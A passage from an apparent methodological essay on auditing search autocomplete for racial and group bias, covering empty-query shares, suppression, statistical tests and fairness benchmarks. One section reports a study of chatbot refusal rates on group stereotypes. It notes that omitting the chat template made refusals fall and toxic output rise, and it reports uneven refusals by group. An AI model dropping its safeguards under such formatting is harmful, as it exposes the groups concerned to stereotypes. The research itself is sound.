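Averaging the number of suggestions over all the collection dates avoids this distortion. Haak and Schaer (2021) used a more detailed method. They criticised earlier work, including that of Bonart and colleagues, for giving a suggestion that appeared once the same weight as one that was always there. Using 34 months of data, collected twice a day, they calculated how often a topic filled each place on the list and gave less weight to lower places. The first place counts fully, the third counts half and the tenth a little under 30%. An audit of racial groups could use the same weights to estimate how much a user would notice about each group, if it ran for long enough. Monthly collection for a year, with identical queries for all groups, would be a reasonable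 minimum, because it would also show whether a gap like the one in the summer of 2023 lasts.

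## Queries that return no suggestions

Of the 84 queries that Ha and colleagues typed about Hispanic people, 77 produced no relevant suggestion in any state or round of collection. The empty-query share, meaning the share of a group's queries that return nothing relevant, was therefore 92% for Hispanic people. It was 80% for Asian people (67 empty queries), 58% for Black people (49) and 57% for White people (48). A group's total number of suggestions does not show this share, because ten suggestions can come from one query or from ten queries with one suggestion each.

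### How much of the gap comes from empty queries

The number of suggestions per query is the share of queries that are productive, meaning they return anything relevant, multiplied by the yield, which is the number of different suggestions per productive query. For White people, 36 of the 84 queries were productive and gave 99 suggestions in total, so the rate is 36/84 × 99/36, or 0.43 × 2.75 = 1.18.

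| Group | Empty-query share | Chance that a query returns something | Yield per productive query | Suggestions per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57% | 43% | 2.75 | 1.18 |
| Black | 58% | 42% | 2.71 | 1.13 |
| Asian | 80% | 20% | 2.18 | 0.44 |
| Hispanic | 92% | 8% | 1.43 | 0.12 |

The White total is 9.9 times the Hispanic total. Queries about White people were about 5.1 times as likely to return suggestions, and those that did returned about 1.9 times as many on average. If 36 Hispanic queries had returned suggestions instead of seven, with the same average per query, the Hispanic total would have been about 51. If the seven had matched the White average, the total would have been only about 19. Most of the gap therefore comes from the queries that returned nothing. The same is true of the smaller gap between White and Asian people. The White total is 2.7 times the Asian total,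 because queries about White people were about 2.1 times as likely to return suggestions and returned about 1.3 times as many when they did.

The yields are less reliable than the empty-query shares because the researchers calculated them after removing duplicates. This lowered the yield across all four groups from 3.2 to 2.5. If half of the 60 removed suggestions were White and none were Hispanic, the White yield would originally have been 3.6, or 2.5 times the Hispanic yield. The factor of 5.1 would stay the same, because removing a duplicate does not make a productive query empty.

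The empty-query shares are also minimums. Ha and colleagues pooled their 15 runs, so a query counts as productive even if it returned a relevant suggestion only once, in one state. A single visitor would probably have seen more empty queries than the table shows.

### Why a query can come back empty

YouTube lists five reasons a search term may have no predictions. The term may be unpopular or too new. It may link an insulting or sensitive word to a name, users may have reported the suggestion, or the term may violate YouTube's policies. The first two reasons concern demand, and the other three are forms of suppression.

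The audit also counts a query as empty if all its suggestions are about colours. This probably happened often for White and Black people and rarely for Hispanic people. The share of queries that returned a blank list was therefore probably below 57% for White people, while the Hispanic figure may be close to the true share of blank lists. If so, the gap in blank lists is wider than the table shows. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting, for each group, the shares of queries that returned no suggestions, only irrelevant suggestions, and at least one relevant suggestion.

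Counting only suggestions that contained the typed group term would have raised the share of Hispanic queries with no suggestions even further. If "A Hispanic should" and "A Hispanic girl should" returned only suggestions about Latino and Spanish accents, five queries would still have had suggestions and 94% would have had none.

Technical faults may also explain why a query returns no suggestions. In *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, compared the inappropriate suggestions of several search engines and found relatively few from Bing. It thought Bing's slow responses might be the reason, since some suggestions may never have reached the browser. Among the 762 queries that returned a suggestion, Bing gave more slanderous ones than Google. Slow responses probably don't explain the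 YouTube results, because the same query would have had to fail in all 15 runs.

The other possible explanations for an empty result are that few people type the phrase, the site has little content on it, the auditor chose the wrong word, or the platform blocks the phrase. Testing each one requires different evidence.

To test whether low demand explains the blank list, the auditor needs data on search traffic, which is more useful for comparing phrases than as a raw figure. The auditor could collect phrases on unrelated subjects that people type about as often as "Hispanic people can" and check how many return suggestions. If nearly all do, low traffic is a poor explanation for the blank list. The auditor needs many such phrases because popularity is only one of the things that affect what autocomplete shows.

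Low demand also makes a group's suggestions easier to manipulate. Hazen and colleagues describe "data voids", topics that few or no users have searched for and that reputable sources do not cover. Because a rare phrase has few competing queries, people who coordinate their searches can plant a suggestion for it more easily than for a popular phrase. A later audit might then find suggestions where there were none, although ordinary interest in the group has not changed.

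An auditor can check whether missing content explains a blank suggestion list by running the full search and counting the videos about the group. If there are plenty, missing content is not the explanation. A wrong group term is a strong candidate explanation for the Hispanic result, and testing synonyms would reveal it. It is a weaker explanation for the Asian result, since "Asian" is an everyday word in American English.

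Suppression is the hardest to establish, because the evidence must show that people want the suggestion and that the platform withholds it. Comparing search engines can help. If a phrase returns no suggestions on one engine but does on another in the same language, people are evidently typing it somewhere. Choenni and colleagues found that Google's hate-speech filter disabled completions for frequently targeted groups, so they added Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and got most of their offensive stereotypes from Yahoo. Records from before and after a policy change are better evidence, especially if the auditor also tracks similar phrases that the new policy does not cover.

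### What Google's rules remove

Google has changed its policies several times, which gives auditors some dates to work with. In 2016 journalists reported that typing "are Jews" into Google brought up "are Jews evil". Alina Leidinger of the University of Amsterdam says in *Choosing Our Words Carefully*, a podcast interview with Hendrix and Rand (2023), that Google had until then described its suggestions as a reflection of what was on the web. Google then made emergency removals. In 2018 it extended its rule against predictions that were hateful toward groups defined by race, religion, gender and similar characteristics to cover hateful predictions about any individual or group, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expanding types of predictions they remove from autocomplete*. It made exceptions for compelling public interest and for song or book titles, provided that a word such as "lyrics"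 showed that the searcher was looking for a particular work.

According to Google's current help page, automated systems are meant to catch predictions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that lead to such content. When staff remove a violation by hand, they also remove "closely-related variations". The policy also bans predictions that accuse individuals or groups of serious malevolent acts without well-established or expert evidence, and it allows exceptions for artistic, educational and historical material. It sets no rule about how many suggestions a group should have, so a moderator could follow it exactly and still leave searches about one group without suggestions.

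Removing close variations makes blank lists more likely. If a moderator deletes one insulting completion of "Asian women are", the system may also delete several related ones, some of which may be harmless. Google accepts the loss of harmless suggestions, especially for people's names, because users can still type the whole query.

In May 2026, Google announced AI-powered suggestions for its search box. Search Engine Roundtable reported in June that Google had since begun testing autocomplete in the box where users type follow-up questions to its AI Mode (*Google AI Mode Ask Anything Box With Autocomplete*, 2026). Google was changing how it produces and displays suggestions, so an auditor who finds more or fewer suggestions about a group after May 2026 cannot assume that moderation is the reason.

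People can easily misread an empty list of suggestions. In the summer of 2024, Google gave no predictions for queries about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump, and some users accused it of censorship. According to Search Engine Journal, Google blamed outdated protections related to political violence. Predictions were also missing for some political figures, which Google attributed to a bug that affected politicians of all parties. In *Are Google, Meta AI hiding Trump information?*, PolitiFact tried to recreate a search from a video shared by the account Libs of TikTok. Typing "President Donald" into the Google app brought up Donald Trump first, followed by "President Donald Duck" and "President Donald Regan".

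Users tend to explain missing suggestions with their own theories. Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) presents research by Shagun Jhaver, who also worked on the YouTube audit. He found that people see suggestions as the output of an opaque system and draw on their experience of social media when thinking about how search companies should moderate suggestions.

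### Blank lists on Google, Baidu, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo

In November 2023, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues queried Google in English and Baidu in Chinese. They entered unfinished questions such as "Why are Asian parents so" for 146 groups in eight categories. Google returned no completions for 21 of the 30 groups (70%) in the category "peoples", which covers race and ethnicity, for 23 of the 47 nationalities (49%), or for any of the seven sexual orientations. Baidu completed the question for every nationality, almost all peoples, and all the sexual orientations except "pansexual people" and "queer people".

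Part of this difference comes from the study's design. The researchers used one English wording for Google but two Chinese wordings for Baidu, and combined the Baidu results, so each group had two chances to get suggestions on Baidu and one on Google. The second chance helped because the two Baidu wordings returned largely different suggestions. Reporting the share of empty queries for each Baidu wording separately would have made the comparison fairer.

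The researchers also found that 53% of Google's suggestions (389 of 734) and 41% of Baidu's (685 of 1,659) did not match the query, because they changed the question, the group or both. For example, "Why are schoolgirls so" could return a question about the number of female students at American universities, or one about why teenagers are depressed. On Google, most of the mismatched suggestions named a different group from the one in the query. Some of the nine peoples for which Google returned suggestions may therefore have had only suggestions about other groups.

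For sexual orientation, the share of empty queries depends on which suggestions count. Baidu returned suggestions for five of the seven groups, so 29% of its queries were empty. But none of those suggestions fit the template, and 60% did not name the group at all. For "Why are bisexual people so", Baidu suggested a question about why people cannot talk about bisexuality. If only suggestions that fit the template count, Baidu's share of empty queries rises to 100%, the same as Google's.

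Liu, Pinoli and colleagues examined the queries that returned no suggestions to find out why. On Baidu they were terms such as "boomers", "hipsters" and "blondes", which are probably unfamiliar to most Chinese users. On Google they included "homeless people", "Black Americans" and "Asian kids", and the researchers thought Google had probably withheld suggestions to avoid spreading stereotypes. That is plausible but hard to confirm for any single term. "Asian parents" was among the three groups with the most Google suggestions, so Google was not blocking the word "Asian". It may have filtered phrase by phrase, or people may search for Asian parents far more often than for Asian kids.

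The blank lists for all seven sexual orientations are better evidence of suppression. The seven include "gay people" and "lesbians", and some people almost certainly ask Google why these groups are "so" something. Baker and Potts found in 2013 that Google offered more negative stereotypes for gay, Black, Jewish and Muslim people than for other groups. Their questions were worded differently, but the change from many negative suggestions to none is much more likely to come from Google removing suggestions over a decade than from people losing interest.

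The researchers treat unanswered queries and mismatched suggestions as signs of possible moderation, but say they cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from moderation and how much from users' own searches. Their data also mix two languages, two countries and two companies, so a gap between Google and Baidu could have many causes.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, also rated the sentiment of the suggestions that fit the question. More than half were negative in every category on both engines, except for nationalities on Google, where the share was below half. Age and gender had the highest rates, and Baidu was more negative than Google in most categories. These rates cover only the suggestions left after any filtering, so they do not show what Google would have displayed for the groups it left blank. People who ask why a group is "so" something are often complaining, so a neutral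 template might have produced far fewer negative suggestions.

Comparing engines in one language removes some of these difficulties. *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), by Leidinger and Richard Rogers, compares Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They found heavy moderation for sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples, and much less for age and gender, where negative stereotypes remained. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated heavily, while Yahoo was more permissive. Leidinger's slides on the study show that the least moderated engine completed "Why are Jews so" with "cheap" and "rich". Because some engines show such stereotypes and others show nothing, low search traffic is unlikely to explain the blanks.

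Blank lists were not limited to groups that face discrimination. Leidinger told Hendrix and Rand that Google offered no completions for Italians or British people, and only "friendly" for Americans. She said the moderation did not match differences in power between groups, and that Google had not explained how it decides which groups to protect. The result for Americans also shows that moderation can shorten a list without emptying it. A group's few suggestions may be flattering because the platform removed the rest, and the empty-query share does not count such cases.

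When Rogers repeated old queries for his 2023 study, he found that Google now moderated suggestions about religion, ethnicity and sexuality heavily, though with gaps, but did not moderate stereotypes about age and gendered professions. Repeating old queries comes close to a before-and-after comparison, since the earlier reports show that the suggestions once existed. But these queries come from cases that attracted publicity, which a company is most likely to have fixed. A suggestion can also disappear because people stopped searching for it.

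The most likely explanation for most of the queries about Hispanic people that returned no suggestions is that few people type "Hispanic" on YouTube in the phrases the researchers chose. If YouTube filtered ethnic terms as heavily as Google Search, the lists should be short for all four racial groups. But queries about Black people returned as many suggestions as those about White people, including crude ones such as "run like a black man is chasing you". It would be strange for a filter to allow these while blocking 77 queries about Hispanic people. The YouTube templates also invite fewer insults than "why are they so", so a filter would have less to remove.

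### The claim that YouTube removed "Black Lives Matter"

Ha and colleagues make one claim of suppression in their YouTube audit, citing "the removal of references to 'Black Lives Matter'" from the suggestions while "White Lives Matter", a slogan hate groups have used, remained. They see this as a sign that YouTube's suggestions diminish Black people's struggle against oppression.

The evidence is two suggestions for the query "Do Whites": "do white lives matter one minute" and "do white lives matter shorts". No query brought up a counterpart about Black lives, but the audit collected nothing from before the summer of 2023 that would show YouTube had once offered such a suggestion and later removed it.

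The queries also gave the slogan few chances to appear. Someone looking for the movement would probably start with "black lives", and none of the 84 queries about Black people begins that way. The closest is "Do Blacks", whose White counterpart produced the two suggestions. But other questions may have filled its list, or few people may phrase the slogan as a question. The question form may be more common for White lives, because "Do white lives matter" is a natural question when arguing about the slogan.

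The audit's figures are hard to reconcile with a general removal of suggestions about racial justice. The researchers sorted 22 suggestions under that theme, 14 from queries about Black people and 8 from queries about White people. One of the 14 is "can't keep a black man down", a line from a 2Pac song about police brutality. The count is not conclusive, because the theme includes suggestions on any side of the subject and the researchers quote few of the 14. YouTube could have blocked the slogan and left other suggestions about racism in place.

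YouTube could also have blocked the slogan for a different reason than the researchers imply. Many insulting searches about the movement presumably contain its name. If YouTube removes close variations of an offensive suggestion, as Google Search does, a filter aimed at those insults could have blocked the harmless slogan too. The movement would lose visibility either way, but in this case the remedy would be a more precise filter.

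Someone testing the claim today could type "black lives" and "white lives" letter by letter in the same session and record the letter at which each list of suggestions disappears. They could also compare search traffic for the two slogans and look for old screenshots or datasets that contain the missing suggestion. If "black lives matter" had much more traffic than "white lives matter" and still no suggestions, suppression would be the best explanation.

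### Refusals by chatbots

A chatbot can decline to complete a question about a group, much as a suggestion system can return a blank list. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers gave seven chatbots question openings such as "Why are", "How do" and "Where should", each followed by the name of a group, and counted how often the chatbots refused to continue. They chose the models in late March 2024, so the results describe chatbots from that time.

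The study measured refusal in two ways. A simple rule flagged any response that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a separate language model judged whether the response as a whole was a refusal. The study also ran the test with a safety prompt, a standing instruction telling the chatbot to avoid harmful content.

| Model | Refusals by the phrase rule | Refusals by the language model's judgement | Phrase rule, with safety prompt |
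|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 72% | 72% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 40% | 32% | 27% |
| Zephyr 7B | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Sailor 7B | 8% | 20% | 9% |
| Starling 7B | 7% | 16% | 24% |
| Falcon 7B | 0% | 29% | 0% |

A chatbot's refusal is easier to interpret than an empty list of search suggestions. The refusal is usually explicit, and low search traffic cannot be the cause, because a language model can complete almost any sentence. An auditor can also download these seven models and repeat the test under identical conditions. However, the auditor cannot see the training that led a model to refuse prompts about one group but answer them about another. For example, the word "gay" triggered refusals in several models, while "bisexual" and "asexual" mostly did not.

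Across the models, questions about peoples and ethnicities drew the most refusals, followed by those about sexual orientation, and religion drew the fewest. Among racial groups, Llama-2 refused most often for questions about White people and less often for Black women, while Qwen refused most often for Asian people, then White people. As on Google, which returned blank lists for Italians and British people, the groups protected were not mainly those with a history of discrimination.

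The category of peoples and ethnicities had the most refusals, 75 across all seven models, but also the most toxic responses. Search engines, by contrast, had left few stereotypes in the categories they moderated most.

Chatbots normally receive each message inside special formatting that marks who is speaking. When Leidinger and Rogers left it out, so that the models worked more like an autocomplete tool, refusal rates fell below 20% for almost every category. Toxic responses rose from 6 to 148 for Mistral and from 0 to 155 for Starling.

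The two measures of refusal agreed on only 77% of responses. For example, Falcon's refusal rate was zero by the phrase rule because it never opened with an apology. But it sometimes completed a question with a stereotype and then added that it could not provide a response, which the other measure could count as a refusal.

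## Comparing groups: rates, uncertainty and benchmarks

In the YouTube audit, 43% of the queries about White people returned a relevant suggestion, compared with 8% of the queries about Hispanic people. The difference between these rates is about 35 percentage points, and their ratio is 5.1. Research on fair algorithms uses both measures, usually under the names "statistical parity difference" and "disparate impact ratio". The 2022 survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* relays one researcher's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret.

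### Differences and ratios

Ratios are sensitive to small counts. If ten Hispanic queries had returned something instead of seven, the ratio would have fallen from 5.1 to 3.6, while the difference would have shrunk only from 35 to 31 percentage points. When one group's count is zero, as it was for "White girls" in Google's Keyword Planner, the ratio can't be calculated.

A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. In the same data, queries about White people were 5.1 times as likely as queries about Hispanic people to return suggestions, but queries about Hispanic people were 1.6 times as likely to return none (77 queries against 48). The difference in rates is 35 percentage points for either outcome.

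These two ratios tend to move in opposite directions when an outcome becomes more or less common. Scanlan (2014) illustrates this in *Race and Mortality Revisited* with a test that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail. If the examiners lower the pass mark so that only 5% of the first group fails, about 13% of the second will. The ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, and the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, although nobody's ability has changed. A popularity cutoff for search suggestions works much like a pass mark. If YouTube lowered its cutoff, more queries about every group would return suggestions. The gap between White and Hispanic people would then probably look smaller to an auditor comparing productive queries and larger to one comparing empty queries.

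Scanlan also gives a measure that changes little with the pass mark. It estimates how many standard deviations apart the two groups' centres are, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of the same width. For Black and White incomes in 2004, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.55 at three poverty thresholds, while the ratio of the poverty rates ranged from 2.08 to 2.48. In the YouTube data, it is about 1.2 for White and Hispanic people and 0.65 for White and Asian people. But only YouTube could check whether the popularity of its search phrases roughly follows a bell curve.

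Differences between rates mislead mainly when both rates are low. If 4% of queries about one group return suggestions and 0.4% of queries about another do, the difference is only 3.6 percentage points, although queries about the first group are ten times as likely to return suggestions. Differences can also shrink while ratios grow. *Measuring health disparities* (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015) gives the example of infant deaths in the United States. Between 1950 and 1988, the gap between Black and White babies fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate rose from 1.64 to 2.07. The paper recommends reporting both measures. An auditor of suggestions should also report the two underlying rates, so that readers can calculate any other comparison.

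Many studies judge a ratio against 0.80. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), this convention comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The YouTube ratios, measured against the White rate, are 0.97 for Black people, 0.47 for Asian people and 0.19 for Hispanic people, so the last two would fall below the threshold. But the rule is about employers choosing among applicants, and search phrases are not applicants. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to the convention even as a summary of the law, because a legal case starts with a statistical test comparing the affected group with a relevant population and also requires a causal link.

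### How certain the YouTube figures are

Seven productive queries out of 84 is a small number, and a few different templates could have made it four or twelve. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits the YouTube data because it behaves better than the usual textbook formula when a rate is close to zero. For a share p of n queries, its limits are

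(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Hispanic people, p is 0.083 and n is 84, which gives 10.2% plus or minus 6.1 points, or about 4% to 16%.

| Group | Productive queries | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 36 of 84 | 43% | 33% to 54% |
| Black | 35 of 84 | 42% | 32% to 52% |
| Asian | 17 of 84 | 20% | 13% to 30% |
| Hispanic | 7 of 84 | 8% | 4% to 16% |

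The White and Hispanic intervals are far apart. The audit found no statistically significant difference between White and Black people, but that doesn't prove that YouTube treats the two groups alike. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 14 points in favour of Black people to 16 points in favour of White people, so the audit could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

The gap between Asian and Hispanic people is borderline. A standard test gives p ≈ 0.03, meaning that if the two underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. But four groups make six possible comparisons, and the more comparisons an auditor runs, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.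 One of its methods, Holm's procedure, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The p-value for the Asian and Hispanic comparison is the fifth smallest, so the procedure doubles its unrounded value to about 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

These calculations treat the 84 queries as a random sample from a larger pool of similar queries. Ha and colleagues did not choose them at random, so the intervals give only a rough idea of how much the results might have changed with other queries of the same kind. The intervals also leave out any effect of choosing the word "Hispanic".

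### Overlapping queries and matched templates

The calculations also assume that the queries are independent, but the audit's queries overlap. In Ha and colleagues' data, the single question "how can a black person get curly hair" helped make three queries productive.

Researchers who test language models have a similar problem when several questions refer to the same text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from sample to sample. To cluster it, researchers take every pair of questions in the same group, multiply their scores' distances from the overall average, and add these products to the ordinary calculation. The products are mostly positive, and increase the error, when a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, but they roughly cancel out when the results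 are unrelated. For White people in the YouTube audit, the ordinary standard error is 5.4 points. If the singular and plural versions of each query always gave the same result, the clustered error would be 7.6 points, the same as if the researchers had typed only 42 queries.

Overlap among the queries matters less for larger gaps. By a rough calculation, the difference between White and Hispanic people would still be significant if the 84 queries were equivalent to only 13 independent ones. The difference between White and Asian people would need about 33, and the one between Asian and Hispanic people about 67, even without the correction for six comparisons. Overlap could therefore easily make the smallest gap non-significant, but not the largest.

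Matching the queries makes the comparison between groups more precise. Every query about White people has a counterpart for each other group, such as "Can a White woman" and "Can a Hispanic woman". Some wordings probably return little for any group, and comparing counterparts keeps this variation from obscuring differences between groups. Similarly, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that when two models answer the same questions and tend to do well on the same ones, the paired standard error is smaller than the unpaired one.

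McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which one query returned something and its counterpart did not. Ha and colleagues published group totals but not the result of each query, so nobody else can count these pairs, though the totals limit the possible splits. For White and Hispanic people, the split is between 29 pairs to none and 36 to seven, and p is below 0.0001 throughout that range. For Asian and Hispanic people, it is between ten to none (p = 0.002) and 17 to seven (p = 0.06). Without the unpublished data, we therefore can't tell whether YouTube returned suggestions significantly more often for Asian than for Hispanic people.

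McNemar's test still treats the pairs as independent. Resampling whole clusters deals with both problems. The auditor groups related queries into clusters, keeping the results for all four groups together, then draws clusters at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. The auditor repeats this several thousand times, calculates the gap between the groups in each draw, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for paraphrased questions, resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

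Choosing the clusters is difficult. Pairing singular with plural, the obvious choice, misses overlaps between templates, such as the one shown by the curly-hair question. Clustering by the type of person named (man, woman, boy and so on) would catch more of these overlaps but leave only six clusters, too few for reliable resampling. The YouTube audit would have needed more varied templates to solve this problem.

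Resampling also works badly for totals such as 99 and 10, which count distinct suggestions. A random draw leaves out about a third of the clusters and includes others more than once, which adds no new suggestions, so the resampled totals come out too low. Auditors can avoid this by testing the share of productive queries, or the number of suggestions including repeats. They should not run a test that treats the 241 suggestions as independent observations, since a single popular query can supply several of them.

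For others to run any of these tests, the auditor has to publish one row for each query in each run. Each row should give the group term, the template, the place, the date and the full list of suggestions in order, including any the auditor judged irrelevant, marked as such. Queries that returned no suggestions should have rows too. An auditor who stores only the merged list of suggestions cannot reconstruct these rows later, so it is best to settle the format before the study begins. Lahey and Beasley's technical guide to correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications, ends with a checklist for use at that stage. The guide also covers how to match outcomes to inputs, how to store data and when to use clustering.

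### Four benchmarks for a fair share

A test can show that two groups' rates differ, but calling either group under-represented requires a benchmark. Lawyers have to choose one even when they agree on a method. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* gives the example of firefighters who serve Brooklyn, where the share of women could be compared with the share in Brooklyn or in New York City as a whole. For suggestions and recommendations, the main candidates are equal shares, population shares, shares of user demand and shares of available content.

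Under an equal-shares benchmark, each of four groups should get 25% of the output, whatever its size. This assumes that people curious about one group deserve as much help as people curious about another. Critics of erasure are the most likely to defend this benchmark. Its weakness is that the fair share depends on how many groups the auditor lists. If the YouTube audit had included Native Americans, who make up about 2% of the population, their fair share would have been 20%, and every other group's would have dropped to 20%.

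Using population shares as the benchmark assumes that a group deserves attention in proportion to its numbers. People who want the media to look like the country would defend this, and official statistics are available. But it allots small groups almost no visibility. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.3% of the US population, so their share of 241 suggestions would be less than one. The auditor also has to choose which population to use. YouTube's users differ from US residents, and California and Texas, where Ha and colleagues collected some of their suggestions, have much larger Hispanic shares than the country as a whole.

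A search company would probably prefer shares of user demand as the benchmark, in line with Google's argument that autocomplete predicts what people already mean to type. This benchmark treats past searches as evidence of what people want, although they also reflect earlier suggestions, since a phrase that autocomplete keeps offering gets more clicks. Even by this benchmark, a popularity cutoff can leave a group under-represented, but only the company has the search data needed to check.

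The last benchmark is each group's share of the available content, such as the share of YouTube videos that are about that group. Search engineers might defend it because a search tool can only find what exists, and so might creators who want their share of the audience. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) separates two versions, one based on all items in a collection and the other only on those relevant to the search. The choice matters if a group has many videos but few that are relevant. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) criticizes equal and population shares for ignoring the possibility that some groups produce more relevant content than others.

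A benchmark based on the supply of content may itself reflect unequal visibility, because creators whose videos YouTube rarely recommends have less reason to make more. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) allows a target based on potential as well as actual providers, but estimating how many people would have made videos under fairer conditions is guesswork.

Benchmarks based on user demand can also differ from those based on available content. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) compared the gender balance of authors in individual readers' ratings with that in the whole pool of rated books. The average reader's list was slightly closer to an even balance of men and women than the pool was, so recommendations that matched the pool would have been slightly less balanced than users' own reading.

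### The YouTube shares against equal and population shares

Of the 241 different suggestions in the YouTube audit, 41% came from queries about White people, 39% from queries about Black people, 15% from queries about Asian people and 4% from queries about Hispanic people. For comparison, the Census Bureau estimated that the U.S. population in July 2025 was 56.1% White and not Hispanic, 13.5% Black, 6.9% Asian and 20.5% Hispanic.

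These categories overlap because the Census Bureau counts Hispanic origin separately from race. Its six racial categories add up to 100%, and Hispanic people may belong to any of them, so the Black and Asian figures include some people who are also in the Hispanic figure. The overlap is largest for White people, who make up 72.3% of the population when White Hispanic people are included. An auditor who used that figure would find White people's share on YouTube 31 points below their population share instead of 15.

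Pew Research Center's *The U.S. electorate's changing racial and ethnic makeup* (2026) avoids the overlap by counting adults as White, Black or Asian only if they report a single race and are not Hispanic. *Population Distribution by Race/Ethnicity*, from the health policy organisation KFF, gives non-overlapping shares for 2024: 56.4% White, 11.6% Black, 6.2% Asian and 20.1% Hispanic. The remainder are mostly people of more than one race, whom the YouTube audit did not cover. The table's last column rescales KFF's figures so the four groups total 100%.

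| Group | Suggestions | Share of suggestions | Equal share | Population share, four groups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99 | 41% | 25% | 60% |
| Black | 95 | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| Asian | 37 | 15% | 25% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 10 | 4% | 25% | 21% |

Asian and Hispanic people are under-represented if the benchmark is an equal share for each group. If the benchmark is population, Black people have more than three times their share, Asian people more than twice theirs, White people about two-thirds and Hispanic people about a fifth. Hispanic people are the only group under-represented on both benchmarks, and would have needed about 51 of the 241 suggestions to match their share of the population.

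The conclusion that YouTube under-represents minoritised groups therefore holds for Hispanic people by both standards, for Asian people only by equal shares, and for Black people by neither. The high share for Black people does not show that they are treated well, because the count includes insulting suggestions.

### Women and nonwhite politicians in image search

Comparison is simpler for Google image searches of members of parliament, because a parliament's make-up is often on record. In *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) distinguish two kinds of under-representation. It is absolute when women make up less than half of the people shown, and relative when they make up a smaller share of the images than of the parliament.

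In August 2023, an audit searched Google Images from 56 countries for the name of each chamber of parliament followed by the word "person", in the country's main language. Amazon's face-analysis software then classified the people in the first 75 images as men or women. Women made up 29.2% of the people shown for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, both well below half but slightly above their 26.7% share of the world's members of parliament. A second audit in March 2024, covering 11 countries and about 152,000 images, found shares of 22.5% and 27.0%.

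The averages hide differences in both directions. Google showed significantly too few women for 20 of the 84 chambers and significantly too many for 21. Its results for the US House of Representatives matched the real membership. Its results for the US Senate showed 5.8 points too few women, but the interval runs from 11.6 to 0.07 points too few, and a few such barely significant results would turn up by chance among 84 comparisons. In the second audit, a chamber with one percentage point more women had only half a point more in its images, so the results followed real differences between parliaments but understated them.

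Neither audit measured race. The researchers objected to labelling people's race by their appearance, and software that does this has racial biases. Governments rarely publish the race of their legislators, so there is usually no benchmark to compare the images with.

Race would also have complicated the idea of absolute under-representation. Women are about half the population, so equal shares and population shares give them nearly the same target, but for racial groups the two targets are far apart. In the 2023–2025 US House, 26% of members were nonwhite, compared with 41% of the population. A page of images in which 26% of the politicians were nonwhite would match the House but fall 15 points short of the population.

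The researchers then ran two experiments to test whether skewed results affect people's beliefs. In the first, 607 people in the United States and Britain viewed a mock page of Google images of politicians for at least 20 seconds. One version showed as many women as men, and the other showed one woman for every nine men. People who saw the skewed page underestimated women's share of the lower chamber by 10.9 points on average, while those who saw the balanced page estimated it almost exactly.

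The second experiment, with 781 American participants, introduced race by adding pages on which nonwhite politicians were scarce. People who saw these pages estimated the nonwhite share of the House 10.6 points lower than people who saw a page balanced by race and gender. When women were scarce as well, the estimate was 12.5 points lower. Rohrbach and colleagues link the lower estimates to a belief that nonwhite candidates are less likely to win elections. The lower estimates were also associated with a weaker sense that government listens to people like them among participants overall, but not among Republicans.

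The race results don't show effects for Black, Asian or Hispanic politicians separately, because the researchers grouped them together as nonwhite. Participants in the second experiment gave no estimate before seeing the images. The balanced page also led people to overestimate the nonwhite share slightly, and this accounts for part of the 10.6 points. The researchers randomly assigned the images but not the beliefs that followed, so the evidence linking lower estimates to views about electability is weaker than the evidence that the images affected the estimates.

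The skew was also far more extreme than the audits found on average. In real searches, women made up more than a fifth of the people in the images, rather than a tenth, and usually close to their true share. Nobody has tested whether a modest shortfall or a short list of search suggestions affects beliefs in the same way. Someone reading ten suggestions about one group has no obvious way to notice that another group has 99.

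## How much is shown and how harmful it is

Output volume counts every suggestion equally, whether or not it is harmful. In the YouTube audit, "black people can dance to anything" and "run like a black man is chasing you" each added one to the total for Black people. To judge how a group fares, an auditor also needs the harmful share, which is the fraction of suggestions about the group that are harmful.

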